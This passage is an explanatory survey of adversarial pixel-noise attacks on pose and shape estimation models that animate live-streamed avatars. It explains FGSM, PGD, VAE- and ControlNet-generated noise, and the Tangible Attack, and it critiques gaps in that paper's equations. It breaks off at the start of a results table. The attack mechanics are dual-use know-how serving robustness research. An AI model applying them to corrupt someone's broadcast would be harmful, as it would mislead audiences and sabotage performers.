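# Adversarial attacks on expressive human pose and shape estimation in digital humans and live streaming

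## How does a camera image become a moving digital human, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

A digital human is a computer-rendered character. In the systems covered here, a real person controls it by moving in front of an ordinary camera. Software estimates the pose of the person's body, fingers and face, and the character copies it. Computer-vision researchers call the estimation step expressive human pose and shape estimation, or EHPS. It is "expressive" because it includes the hands and face, whereas older work recovered only the trunk and limbs. An EHPS model is a neural network that takes one image and returns the numbers that pose a 3D body.

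Altering an image's pixels in the right pattern, often by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, can make a neural network's output badly wrong. Researchers have built such adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade, but work on expressive human pose and shape estimation (EHPS) is much more recent. *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack designed for EHPS models, the Tangible Attack (TBA). *LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from a team with several of the same members, followed with an attack meant to be invisible. Both teams are concerned with live streaming, where a corrupted estimate could make an avatar move incorrectly in front of an audience.

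### One frame, from camera to broadcast

When a presenter's avatar hosts a live show at 25 frames per second, the camera delivers a new grid of pixels every 40 milliseconds. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A separate network, the person detector, first draws a box around the presenter. The software then cuts out the box, resizes it to the dimensions the EHPS model expects, and passes only this crop to the model. If the show has one performer but the detector draws several boxes, the software can keep only the largest.

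Mistakes at this stage carry forward. *One-Stage 3D Whole-Body Mesh Recovery with Component Aware Transformer* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced OSX, one of the models that TBA targets. In the instructions for its code, Lin and colleagues warn that inaccurate boxes are the likely cause when the estimated points do not line up with the person. They recommend using a better detector or drawing the box by hand, but a presenter has no time to draw boxes during a live broadcast.

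Next, the EHPS model turns the crop into pose numbers. An early method, presented by Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues in *Expressive Body Capture* (2019), located landmarks in the flat image, then repeatedly adjusted a 3D body until its projected joints matched them. This process, called fitting, is slow. *Monocular Expressive Body Regression through Body-Driven Attention* (2020) introduced direct regression for the whole expressive body, in which a network predicts the numbers from the image without the fitting loop. It was more accurate and much faster. All the models in the attack papers use direct regression.

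They also treat each frame on its own, so the raw estimates tremble slightly from one frame to the next. A live system would normally smooth them. The simplest filter mixes the new estimate with the previous smoothed value:

smoothed value = a × new estimate + (1 − a) × previous smoothed value

With a = 0.3, one bad frame moves the avatar 30% of the way to the wrong pose, so an attacker who spoils an occasional frame makes it twitch. Five bad frames in a row, all wrong in the same direction, move it 83% of the way, which is enough to produce a gesture.

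The avatar rarely has the presenter's proportions, so the next step, retargeting, copies the joint rotations onto the character's own skeleton and maps the expression numbers to its face controls. A graphics engine then draws the character, and an encoder compresses the video and sends it to the platform. Because the audience never sees the camera image, noise that would look obvious in the camera feed could go unnoticed by viewers. Only a person or program watching that feed could catch it.

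A camera with an EHPS model is only one way to move a digital human. Performers can also wear suits with inertial sensors or reflective markers, track their faces with a phone, or use software that generates lip movements from audio. The Panoptic Studio, a research studio, used 480 cameras for the feet and another 31 high-definition cameras for the face and hands, according to Pavlakos and colleagues. Image noise computed against an EHPS model cannot affect an avatar driven by a sensor suit or audio.

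It is hard to tell from the research how many live avatars run on EHPS. Li and colleagues list live streaming, virtual reality and gaming as uses in their introduction, and *CoEvoer* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer model, adds online education and video conferencing. Neither introduction names a product or a studio. The papers' affiliations include companies (Alibaba for *CoEvoer*, the glasses maker Xreal for TBA), which suggests commercial interest but is little evidence of deployment.

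### The numbers a model returns

The models all produce settings for SMPL-X, a 3D body that Pavlakos and colleagues learned from 5,586 scans of people. Its surface is a mesh of 10,475 points, called vertices. The settings are a much shorter list of numbers that controls all the vertices, so the models don't have to estimate each one separately.

Both attack papers use the same list of 179 numbers. Of these, 159 describe 53 joint rotations, with three numbers each: 22 rotations for the body, including one that turns the whole figure, 15 for each hand and 1 for the jaw. Ten more numbers describe the person's build, and the last ten describe the facial expression. Zhao and colleagues, who work on accuracy rather than attacks, use the same split. *SMPLer-X* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2023) has 55 rotations because it includes the two eyeballs, and the original SMPL-X paper has 119 numbers because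 it compresses the finger rotations into 24.

From those numbers SMPL-X builds a mesh in two steps. The first starts from a template body in a neutral pose and shifts its vertices:

shaped body = template + build offsets + expression offsets + pose corrections

The pose corrections depend on the joint rotations and fix the surface where bending an elbow or knee would otherwise distort it. In the second step, which animators call linear blend skinning, the model computes this body's joint positions and rotates the vertices around them. A vertex near the elbow follows both the upper arm and the forearm, in proportions learned from the scans.

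The rotations form a chain that runs outward from the pelvis, so an error at one joint shifts everything further along the chain. If the estimated shoulder rotation is off by 10 degrees, the elbow, wrist and fingers all move, and a wrist 550 mm from the shoulder ends up about 96 mm from its true position. The same error at the last joint of a finger moves the tip by about 4 mm. An attack that only tries to make the total error large will gain most from errors in joints near the trunk.

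### Measuring the error

To score an estimate, researchers compare the estimated body with a reference body for the same frame. The attack papers use four measures, all in millimetres. *Accurate 3D Hand Pose Estimation for Whole-Body 3D Human Mesh Estimation* (Moon, Choi and Lee, 2020) defines them. The mean per-joint position error (MPJPE) is the average distance between each estimated joint and the matching reference joint, after the estimated body is shifted so that the two pelvises align. The mean per-vertex position error (MPVPE) does the same with the points of the mesh. PA-MPJPE and PA-MPVPE first apply Procrustes analysis, which also rotates and rescales the estimate to fit the reference as closely as possible.

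A flat figure with four joints (pelvis, neck and two wrists) shows the difference between MPJPE and PA-MPJPE. The neck is 500 mm from the pelvis, one wrist 700 mm and the other 800 mm. If the model gets the posture right but tips the whole figure sideways by 5.7 degrees, each joint moves by a tenth of its distance from the pelvis. The errors are 0, 50, 70 and 80 mm, so the MPJPE, their mean, is 50 mm. Procrustes analysis rotates the figure upright again, so the PA-MPJPE is zero. If the model instead places three joints perfectly and one wrist 200 mm out of place, the MPJPE is again 50 mm, but no rotation or rescaling of the whole figure can remove the error, so the PA-MPJPE stays well above zero.

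Both mistakes matter for a digital human. A presenter who tilts for no reason looks wrong on screen even when the PA error is zero, and a misplaced hand can change the meaning of a gesture. The averages also don't show which frames went wrong. A rise of 15 mm could come from a slight drift in every frame or a severe failure in one frame out of twenty, and the difference would matter to a broadcaster.

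For hands and face, Moon and colleagues align the wrists and the neck instead of the pelvis. They note that a wrong wrist rotation sharply raises the hand MPVPE, since the measure does not correct for rotation. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues report a hand MPVPE of 30.88 mm for one accurate model on clean images, but only 8.47 mm for the PA version. Most of the hand error comes from the direction in which the hand points rather than from the fingers.

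### The victim models and the test sets

TBA was tested on three families of models. Moon and colleagues built the oldest, Hand4Whole, from separate networks for the body, hands and face. The body network receives an image reduced to 256 by 192 pixels and predicts where the hands and face are. Hand4Whole then crops those regions from a higher-resolution copy of 512 by 384 pixels and passes them to the hand and face networks. The body network also uses information about the knuckles from the hand network to predict the wrists more accurately.

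OSX estimates the body, hands and face with a single network, a transformer. Lin and colleagues argue that separate networks for each part cannot share information properly, and that combining their results produces unnatural wrists. OSX estimates the body first, then enlarges the hand and face regions of its internal feature map to estimate those parts.

SMPLer-X also uses a single network, but with a simpler design. Cai and colleagues trained it on up to 32 datasets, with 4.5 million examples in total, to see how far performance would improve with more data and larger networks. It comes in four sizes, S, B, L and H. The parameter counts and speeds in the table are from Cai and colleagues, who timed the models on a V100 graphics card, one image at a time, excluding data loading. The errors are those Li and colleagues measured on unaltered images.

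| Model | Parameters | Frames per second | 3DPW, body MPJPE (mm) | UBody, whole-body MPVPE (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand4Whole | – | – | 100.65 | 103.13 |
| OSX | – | 12.2 | 94.31 | 86.37 |
| SMPLer-X-S | 32 million | 36.2 | 82.67 | 57.23 |
| SMPLer-X-B | 103 million | 33.1 | 79.46 | 50.75 |
| SMPLer-X-L | 327 million | 24.4 | 75.85 | 43.26 |
| SMPLer-X-H | 662 million | 17.5 | 75.01 | 41.22 |

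Cai and colleagues consider S and B fast enough for real-time use, and L nearly fast enough. H, the most accurate, would miss more than a quarter of the frames of the 25-frame-per-second show on that card, even without counting the time the detector and renderer need. Newer hardware is faster, but a live service would still have some reason to choose a smaller size.

The two columns of errors come from very different footage. 3DPW consists of 60 video sequences, in which people walk through a city, climb stairs and take the bus. *3D Poses in the Wild Dataset* (von Marcard, Henschel and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first such dataset to include footage from a moving phone camera. The researchers combined the video with readings from motion sensors on the body to obtain the reference poses. The underlying paper, *Recovering Accurate 3D Human Pose in the Wild* (von Marcard et al., 2018),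 reports more than 51,000 frames and an accuracy of 26 mm for the method on another dataset where it could be checked. The reference poses in 3DPW cover the body but not the hands or face, so Cai and colleagues score only 14 body joints on it.

UBody is much closer to a live stream. Lin and colleagues collected more than a million frames from fifteen kinds of scene, including talk shows and online classes, in which the upper body fills most of the picture and the hands and face convey the meaning. Its reference bodies cover the whole body, but they are pseudo-labels, which an annotation pipeline computed from the images. An "error" on UBody is therefore the distance between a model's estimate and the pipeline's own carefully made estimate.

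Attack papers summarise their results as an error growth rate, which is the rise in error as a percentage of the error on the clean image. On UBody, for example, TBA raises the whole-body MPVPE of SMPLer-X-H from 41.22 to 58.13 mm, an increase of 16.91 mm and a growth rate of 41%.

That percentage depends as much on the clean error as on the damage. Under the same attack, Hand4Whole's error rises from 103.13 to 127.88 mm. The increase of 24.75 mm is larger than SMPLer-X-H's, but the growth rate is only 24% because Hand4Whole's clean error was much higher. Clean errors also vary between papers. Cai and colleagues report 54.5 mm for SMPLer-X-H on UBody, compared with 41.22 mm here. The two papers agree almost exactly for this model on 3DPW, so something in the UBody set-up must differ, perhaps the selection of frames or the trained weights. With a clean error of 54.5 mm, the same 16.91 mm increase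 would be a growth rate of 31%.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Call the clean image x and the altered image x′. The difference between them is the perturbation. In the classical setting a model f assigns a label to the image, y is the correct label, and the attacker looks for an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, while ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The second condition is the perturbation bound. The double bars stand for a measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the largest size allowed. One common measure is the biggest change to any single colour value. If ε is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Another measure adds up the squared changes over the whole image, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

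An EHPS model outputs numbers rather than labels, so the first condition has to change. Li and colleagues require the pose, shape and expression numbers for x′ to differ from those for x. This is a very weak test of success, because almost any change to an image shifts the output slightly. The size of the shift matters, which is why the results are in millimetres.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to find a harmful perturbation. The attacker picks a loss L that grows as the output gets worse and runs the image through the model. The attacker then works backwards through the network to find, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. That list of directions is the gradient, ∇L. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full allowance:

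x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The weakness of the method is that the gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. After a step of full size the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The clip operation moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, the value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stay there, or start to fall partway if the gradient changes sign. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, while FGSM needs one of each in total.

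Neither method requires the person's true pose. An attacker can use the squared distance between the model's outputs for x′ and x as the loss, as Li and colleagues do. This distance is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero, and the attacker has to start from an image that already contains some noise.

### Variational autoencoders

Both EHPS attacks obtain starting noise with the help of a variational autoencoder, or VAE. This is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. What distinguishes a VAE from ordinary compression is that the encoder does not return a single code. It returns a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the system draws the actual code z at random around the mean:

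z = μ + σ · (random draw from a normal distribution)

A VAE is trained so that the rebuilt image resembles the original and the codes of all images together follow a standard bell curve. Because the decoder has to work with randomly drawn codes, it learns to turn neighbouring codes into similar, natural-looking images. A small change to the code therefore alters the image along its own shapes and textures, whereas random pixel noise adds grain. VAEs can also encode body poses. Pavlakos and colleagues trained one on about a million poses, with a code of 32 numbers, to keep their fitted bodies out of impossible positions. TBA trains a VAE to produce part of its noise, while LatentStealth slightly shifts the image's own code and decodes the result.

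### Three kinds of access

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's internal weights. An attack that uses the weights or gradients of its target is called a white-box attack. The weights are easy to get for research models such as OSX and SMPLer-X, whose developers have released trained weights for anyone to download. To attack a commercial service this way, the attacker would have to know that it runs one of these models, unmodified. The 41% figure comes from a white-box attack in which Li and colleagues computed the noise with the gradients of SMPLer-X-H and then measured the damage on the same model.

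A transfer attack doesn't require the target model's weights. The attacker computes the noise on a model they have and uses it against the target, hoping that both rely on similar image features. This probably works best between similar models, such as two sizes of SMPLer-X with the same design and training data, and less well between SMPLer-X and Hand4Whole, which has a different design.

In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target's output, so they alter the image, check whether the output gets worse, and adjust. Without gradients, this takes many queries. A crop of 512 by 384 pixels has 589,824 colour values, and testing them one at a time would take as many queries. Practical methods need far fewer because they change many pixels together, but the three queries that Li and colleagues report for LatentStealth would still be strikingly few. In a live show, an outsider can observe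 only the rendered avatar, not the 179 numbers behind it.

The term "black-box" covers both transfer and query attacks, and the two EHPS papers use it differently. The TBA paper uses it for noise computed on SMPLer-X-H and applied to other models, which the LatentStealth paper calls "white-box transferable". LatentStealth, which first appeared as Unnoticeable Black-box Attack, claims that its attacker needs only a few of the target model's outputs.

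## Are pose estimators harder to fool than image classifiers?

Older pose estimators, which mark joints as points in the 2D image, are harder to fool than image classifiers, but an attacker who has the model's weights can still break them almost completely. Researchers' explanations for this greater robustness only partly apply to EHPS models, because those predict joint rotations instead of points.

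### Early attacks on 2D keypoints

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) presented what they call the first successful attack on a deep pose model. They wanted to lower the model's PCKh, the percentage of joints it places within half a head's length of their true position. A gradient attack can't target PCKh directly because moving a joint by one pixel usually leaves the score unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually raise the network's training loss instead and hope that PCKh falls too.

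Cisse and colleagues built a smooth substitute instead:

attack loss = P( score of true position − score of wrong position < γ ) × task loss

Here γ is a random draw from a normal distribution. The probability measures how close the network is to preferring the wrong position, and it changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can compute a gradient. With this loss, the PCKh of an hourglass network, a common design for pose estimation at the time, fell to zero in about 100 steps. With the ordinary training loss, it had not reached zero after 300 steps. The wrong poses still looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or joints taken from another person. That would matter for an avatar, because software could reject an impossible pose more easily than a plausible wrong one.

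Shah, Jain and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019). They attacked six networks on MPII and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, at eight noise limits from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 colour scale. Because the networks differed in clean accuracy, the paper reports PCKh under attack as a percentage of clean PCKh.

The single-step attack FGSM did surprisingly little. At ε = 8, the least affected network kept about 75% of its accuracy on MPII after FGSM, but only about 20% after ten smaller steps. After 100 steps, every network was below 5%. By a rule of thumb from earlier work on classifiers, the number of steps needed for complete failure is the smaller of 1.25ε and ε + 4, which is 10 at ε = 8, but pose models often needed up to 100. Targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong pose, were harder, but 100 steps put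 about 90% of the joints where the attacker wanted them.

The comparison with other tasks is rough. Shah and colleagues attacked no classifiers, and they took their figures for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, from another group's graph. FGSM reduced the segmentation models' accuracy by about 80%, compared with about 30% for pose models. But every wrong pixel lowers a segmentation score, while the pose measure, PCKh, counts a joint as correct if it is within half a head's length of its true position. If a person's head measures 24 cm, a wrist can drift by almost 12 cm without affecting the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this leniency explains part of the gap. TBA's 17 mm increase in error on UBody would hardly change PCKh if spread evenly over the body.

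An iterative attack reduced accuracy most at the hips, which kept 3% of their clean accuracy on average across the networks. The ankles and knees kept 5 to 6%, the wrists and elbows 12 to 13%, the shoulders 20%, the head 24% and the neck 35%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the head's predicted position is hard to move because the head sits in nearly the same place in most training crops, while the limbs appear all over the image. In a talk show the legs are often out of the picture, so the audience mostly sees the joints that were more robust, at least on 2D models.

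An attacker can use the same noise on many images. Shah and colleagues computed a single pattern for each network from its training photographs, with ε = 16, and added it to new images. Accuracy fell to 9.9% of its clean value on average. Most of the patterns show arms, legs and shoulders scattered across the frame when the contrast is turned up. From ratings by 36 people, Shah and colleagues estimate a 78% chance that a viewer would notice noise at ε = 16, and 48% at ε = 8.

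### Labels, heatmaps and coordinates

Classifiers and pose models respond differently to attacks partly because they produce different kinds of output. A classifier picks the label with the highest score. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.51 to 0.49 on a picture of a cat, noise that shifts each score by slightly more than 0.01 can change the label to "dog", which is completely wrong. In a pose model, a little noise usually moves a joint only slightly, so the attacker has to strengthen the noise until the error is large enough to matter.

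Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* that attacks built around class boundaries do not carry over directly to joints. When they tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that succeeds, on a 2D model called HigherHRNet, precision fell by only 2%. Their own method was more effective. It repeatedly ran PGD but kept only the changes to selected pixels, about 4% of the image.

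Pose models also differ from each other in how they produce a position. Most 2D models use heatmaps, according to a survey by Lan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning*. For each joint the network outputs a grid of scores that covers the image, and the highest score marks the joint. In training, the correct grid has a bell-shaped bump around the true position p*:

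H(p) = exp( −‖p − p*‖² / σ² )

A direct regressor skips the grid and turns the image features straight into an x and a y coordinate.

The heatmap probably helps because each score depends mostly on the part of the image around its location. To move the predicted wrist, the noise has to weaken the evidence at the real wrist and create stronger evidence somewhere else. In a regressor, all the features feed into the joint's x and y coordinates, so small changes add up. If 500 features each shift x by 0.1 pixels in the same direction, the joint moves 50 pixels.

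Shah and colleagues compared the two designs on the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The table gives the percentage of its clean PCKh that each network kept after ten attack steps at ε = 8.

| Network | Output | PCKh kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPose (ResNet backbone) | coordinates | 6.8% |
| Hourglass, 2 stages | heatmap | 15.6% |
| ResNet with heatmap, no pre-training | heatmap | 17.3% |
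| Hourglass, 8 stages | heatmap | 18.5% |
| DLCM, which also learns how body parts fit together | heatmap | 21.6% |

DeepPose was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but still did worse than the ResNet heatmap model without pre-training. With pre-training, the heatmap model did almost as well as DLCM.

This ranking fits poorly with the argument about gradual errors. A regressor's output is more continuous than a heatmap model's, because a heatmap's highest score can jump from one peak to another, much as a classifier's label flips. In targeted attacks, Shah and colleagues often saw two peaks, one at the real joint and one at the attacker's target.

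Another proposed explanation has more to do with the attack than the network. A regressor's training loss measures how far the joints are from their true positions, so raising that loss lowers the PCKh fairly directly. A heatmap network's training loss is less closely tied to the PCKh. The *Houdini* result supports this explanation, because a loss that better matched the score broke a heatmap network much faster. Some of the apparent robustness of heatmap networks may therefore come from attacks that use a poorly matched loss.

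2D models are not especially robust to ordinary image corruption either. In *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested 15 kinds, including blur, noise and bad weather. The average precision of a ResNet-50 pose model fell from 70.4 to 47.8. Larger networks lost less, and the team's proposed training method recovered some of the loss.

### When the output is a rotation

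EHPS models resemble the weaker design because they regress their final rotations as numbers. In the closest early test, reported in the expanded version of their study, Shah and colleagues attacked a 3D model that finds joints in the image with heatmaps and then regresses each joint's depth. Ten steps at ε = 8, aimed only at the depth branch, raised the MPJPE from 60 to 360 mm, no better than the 300 to 400 mm of a network with random weights. They take this vulnerability as a reason to move away from direct regression in 3D pose estimation.

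Rotations add a further problem. In a 2D model, an attack can move the elbow and leave the wrist where it was. With rotations, the wrist has to follow. When the shoulder rotation is off by an angle θ at right angles to the arm, a joint at distance r from the shoulder moves by

displacement = 2r · sin(θ/2)

For a 10-degree error, this gives the 96 mm shift at the wrist from the earlier example (2 × 550 × sin 5°), and 52 mm at an elbow 30 cm from the shoulder. Errors further down the limb can increase or reduce the shift. If the arm is straight and the elbow rotation is also off by 10 degrees in the same direction, the wrist is off by 139 mm. If the elbow is off by 10 degrees in the opposite direction, the forearm points the right way again and the wrist error shrinks to 52 mm. An attacker trying to displace a hand would therefore want to rotate all the joints of the arm in the same direction.

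TBA doesn't aim for visible damage. In the squared-distance loss that Li and colleagues use, a ten-degree error at the last finger joint counts as much as one at the shoulder, although the fingertip barely moves. An attack using a loss measured on the mesh might do more visible damage with the same amount of noise.

Procrustes alignment of the whole body removes an error in pelvis rotation from the score but leaves most of a shoulder error. Even the shoulder error can disappear when researchers score the hand separately. The 10-degree shoulder error turns the hand by 10 degrees and shifts the wrist by 96 mm. Aligning the wrists removes the shift, but a knuckle 100 mm from the wrist is still 17 mm off, which raises the hand MPVPE. PA-MPVPE, which applies Procrustes alignment to the hand alone, also removes the turn and gives an error of zero, even though the hand is in the wrong place and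 points the wrong way.

On UBody, TBA adds 16.91 mm to SMPLer-X-H's whole-body MPVPE but only 5.36 mm to its PA-MPVPE. For the hands, the increases are 5.41 mm and 0.62 mm. Most of the added error on UBody therefore comes from a turned or rescaled figure and from hands that point the wrong way, while the finger poses change little. On 3DPW, the body MPJPE rises by 13.42 mm and the PA-MPJPE by 8.82 mm, so a larger share of the added error is in the posture itself.

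### Attacks on 3D bodies before 2025

Li and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their study is the first to use adversarial attacks to investigate systematically how robust expressive human pose and shape estimation is. The claim is limited to expressive models because others had already attacked models of the body alone.

*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) tested four models that estimate a body mesh without detailed hands or a face. It used rendered images of a synthetic person and set 320 software agents to search for poses that each model got wrong. Each agent proposed a pose using the 32-number pose code from Pavlakos and colleagues, measured the model's error on the rendered image, and adjusted its next proposals to increase the error. The agents did not need access to the model's weights or gradients. With a failure threshold of 90 mm, 97.5% of the agents found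 failures in HMR, the weakest model, and 75.3% found them in PARE, the most robust. PARE's average error in the failure regions was 150 mm. When the agents could also place a small object in front of the person, their success rate against PARE rose to 94.5%.

That is a systematic adversarial study of 3D body estimation from two years before TBA, but it covers a different threat. The search changes the person's pose, which an attacker can't do to a presenter during a show, while TBA changes only the pixels.

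Other work is further from TBA. *Towards Robust 3D Pose Transfer with Adversarial Learning* (2024) used gradients to attack a model that copies a pose from one 3D mesh to another, so it altered a mesh rather than a photograph. *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) planted backdoors in 2D models, tampering with them in advance so that a trigger in the image makes them miss the person's pose. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) attacked 2D models using only their outputs.

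Printed clothing is an obvious way to put a harmful pattern in front of a studio camera without touching the video feed, but the known examples target detectors. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports a 57% success rate against the person detector YOLOv2 with a real shirt, and 74% in digital tests. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists several wearable patches from 2018 to 2021 that target object detectors, and *AdvTiles* (2026) also targets detectors, with camouflage clothing. Nobody seems to have published a clothing attack on a pose or body-mesh model, and Shah and colleagues mention "t-shirt attacks" only as future work. Li and colleagues pasted a plain white patch onto the UBody images, and the error of SMPLer-X-H barely changed, from 41.22 mm to 41.20 mm, but this is weak evidence of how the model would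 handle a pattern optimised against it.

An attack on the detector could still disrupt an avatar, because the EHPS model receives only the crop that the detector selects. Shah and colleagues attacked only the separate detector in a 2D system, using ten steps at ε = 8, and the system's precision fell to 7% of its clean value.

TBA's claim to be first seems to hold for pixel noise against models that include the hands and face, but it would be wrong for 3D body estimation in general. The paper cites neither Shah and colleagues nor *PoseExaminer*. "Systematic" is also a generous description, since Li and colleagues report TBA at a single strength and give only averages for the body, hands and face, while Shah and colleagues varied the noise over eight levels and scored each type of joint.

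## How does the Tangible Attack work, and how much error does it add?

The Tangible Attack (TBA) generates two noise images for a photo, adds them together, and refines the sum with PGD. On SMPLer-X-H, the model whose gradients it uses, TBA raises the whole-body error on UBody by 41%. A one-step attack raised the same model's error more, and part of TBA's increase probably comes from the amount of noise it adds.

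Li and colleagues released TBA as a preprint and then published it in *Pattern Recognition* (vol. 170, 2026). The university homepage of Zhaoxin Fan, a co-author, lists the paper under the journal's name with a date of June 2025. *Black-box Adversaries from Latent Space* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LatentStealth, cites the journal version and gives the same errors for TBA on SMPLer-X-H as the preprint, so the main results seem not to have changed during peer review. The preprint describes the attack in a series of equations and a short algorithm, which do not always agree.

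### Two noise images from one photo

The first noise image, β₁, comes from a VAE. Its encoder turns a sheet of random noise into a set of features, while a small separate network extracts features from the clean photo. The VAE combines both sets of features to draw a random code, which it decodes into β₁. Because the photo's features influence the code, the noise can differ from one photo to the next.

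The loss Li and colleagues give for their VAE lacks the usual term that keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. This loss rewards noise that misleads the EHPS model and penalises noise that changes the photo too much. The network is laid out like a VAE, but in practice it is a noise generator with some built-in randomness.

The second noise image comes from ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions. Stable Diffusion's developers added random noise to compressed copies of pictures and trained the network to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the text.

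Text prompts give little control over where things appear in a picture. ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced in 2023, also accepts an image as a guide. For example, a user can supply a stick figure and get a picture of a person in the same pose. ControlNet feeds into Stable Diffusion through layers whose weights start at zero, so it has no effect when training begins. Its influence then grows gradually without damaging what the original network has learned.

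In TBA, the clean photo serves as the guide image, and the text prompt asks for noise. Li and colleagues settled on a prompt for an invisible overlay that blends into the fabric over the person's torso and makes pose estimation less accurate. ControlNet returns a second noise image, β₂, and TBA adds the two:

β = β₁ + β₂

### A loss that needs no true pose

Before training, neither network has any information about which patterns mislead a particular EHPS model. That information comes from SMPLer-X-H. In each of ten training rounds, TBA applies the current noise to the photo, runs the clean and altered photos through SMPLer-X-H, and compares the outputs:

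adversarial loss = −( pose change² + build change² + expression change² )

Each change is the distance between the model's outputs for the altered and clean photos. Training lowers the loss, which drives the two outputs apart. The VAE's full loss also penalizes squared pixel differences between the two photos. ControlNet's loss has the same penalty plus its usual noise-prediction error.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true pose, because the attack compares the model's estimate with the model's own clean output. But pushing an estimate away from the clean output doesn't always push it away from the true pose. If an elbow is bent at 90 degrees and the model estimates 80, an attack that moves the estimate to 95 halves the error. This can even lower the average error. When Li and colleagues attacked the two smallest SMPLer-X models with FGSM, the PA-MPVPE of the hands fell by about 0.4%.

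The loss also adds up quantities on very different scales. SMPL-X expresses rotations in radians, so a ten-degree change in one rotation adds about 0.03 to the sum of squares. A change of one unit in a single build number adds 1, about as much as 33 such rotations. TBA can therefore increase the distance by altering the figure's build. This would raise the MPVPE, but the audience wouldn't see the change because retargeting drops the presenter's build. Li and colleagues describe the distance as weighted, and suitable weights could correct the imbalance, but their equation contains none. They also don't report how much of the added error comes from the build numbers.

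### The PGD stage and its "multi-gradient"

After the ten rounds, TBA leaves the two networks as they are and adjusts the noise directly. It uses PGD, with steps of size v, to increase the distance L between the two outputs:

βₙ₊₁ = βₙ + v · sign(∇L(x + βₙ))

The generated noise also gives PGD the noisy starting point that this kind of loss requires.

Li and colleagues call their refinement a multi-gradient approach. In the introduction, they say the gradients come from the input images and the target model, but in the method section they say the gradients come from the noise and SMPL-X. They presumably mean SMPLer-X, since SMPL-X is only the body model that turns pose numbers into a mesh.

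Their equation contains a single gradient, computed through the EHPS model, that measures how the distance changes with the noise. A separate gradient for the altered photo would be identical, because raising a value in the noise by one raises the same value in the photo by one. "Multi-gradient" makes sense only as a description of the whole attack, because the training rounds also compute gradients for the weights of the VAE and ControlNet. Those gradients also pass through SMPLer-X-H, so TBA never uses a second EHPS model.

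### Gaps in the equations

The preprint has two formulas for applying the noise. In the text, Li and colleagues mix the photo and the noise in equal parts. In the algorithm, they add the noise to the full photo:

text: x′ = 0.5 · x + 0.5 · β

algorithm: x′ = x + β

For a colour value of 120 and a noise value of 40, mixing gives 80 and adding gives 160.

Whether the attack adds the noise to the photo or mixes the two affects what the two networks learn. The pixel penalty is smallest when the altered photo matches the clean one, which requires blank noise if the attack adds, but a copy of the photo if it mixes. With mixing, blank noise would leave the picture at half its brightness. Mixing would also fade the person, which might spoil the estimate even without an adversarial pattern. Li and colleagues report no test with a faded photo.

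A single later measurement is weak evidence that TBA mixes its noise with the image instead of adding it. Li, Geng and colleagues found that TBA changes a colour value by at most 0.48, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixing can't change a value by more than 0.5 if the noise is on the same scale, whereas adding can. But addition could also have produced a maximum of 0.48.

The limit on the PGD stage is also unusual. After each step, TBA applies

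βₙ₊₁ = β₀ + clip( βₙ₊₁ − β₀ )

where β₀ is the noise from the two networks and the clip allows at most a change of ϑ in either direction. Standard PGD keeps the altered photo close to the clean photo. This version keeps the refined noise close to the starting noise, however strong the starting noise was. Suppose the networks have raised a colour value of 120 by 60, and ϑ is 8. The final value can then lie anywhere from 172 to 188, whereas standard PGD with a limit of 8 would stop at 128.

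Li and colleagues formally require the total change to stay below a threshold so that it is imperceptible, but no step in the algorithm enforces this. Only the pixel penalty limits the change the two networks make, and the researchers acknowledge that viewers can often see it.

Anyone reproducing the attack would have to guess several settings. Li and colleagues don't state the number of PGD steps, the step size v or the limit ϑ, and they give no weight for balancing the pixel penalty against the adversarial loss. It's also unclear whether TBA trains both networks afresh for every photo, which would make the attack far slower. The algorithm takes one photo and initialises both networks at the start, which suggests that it does, but the formula for the pixel penalty averages over several images.

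Other problems look like slips. The algorithm has a "return" command before the PGD loop, so it would never reach PGD if implemented literally. If L in the PGD formula were the adversarial loss, which has a minus sign, the plus sign in front of the step would make the attack weaker.

### The error on SMPLer-X-H

To test TBA, Li and colleagues used SMPLer-X-H's gradients to compute noise for the test photos, then ran the same model on the altered photos.

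| Test set and measure | Clean (mm) | Under TBA (mm) | Added (mm) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
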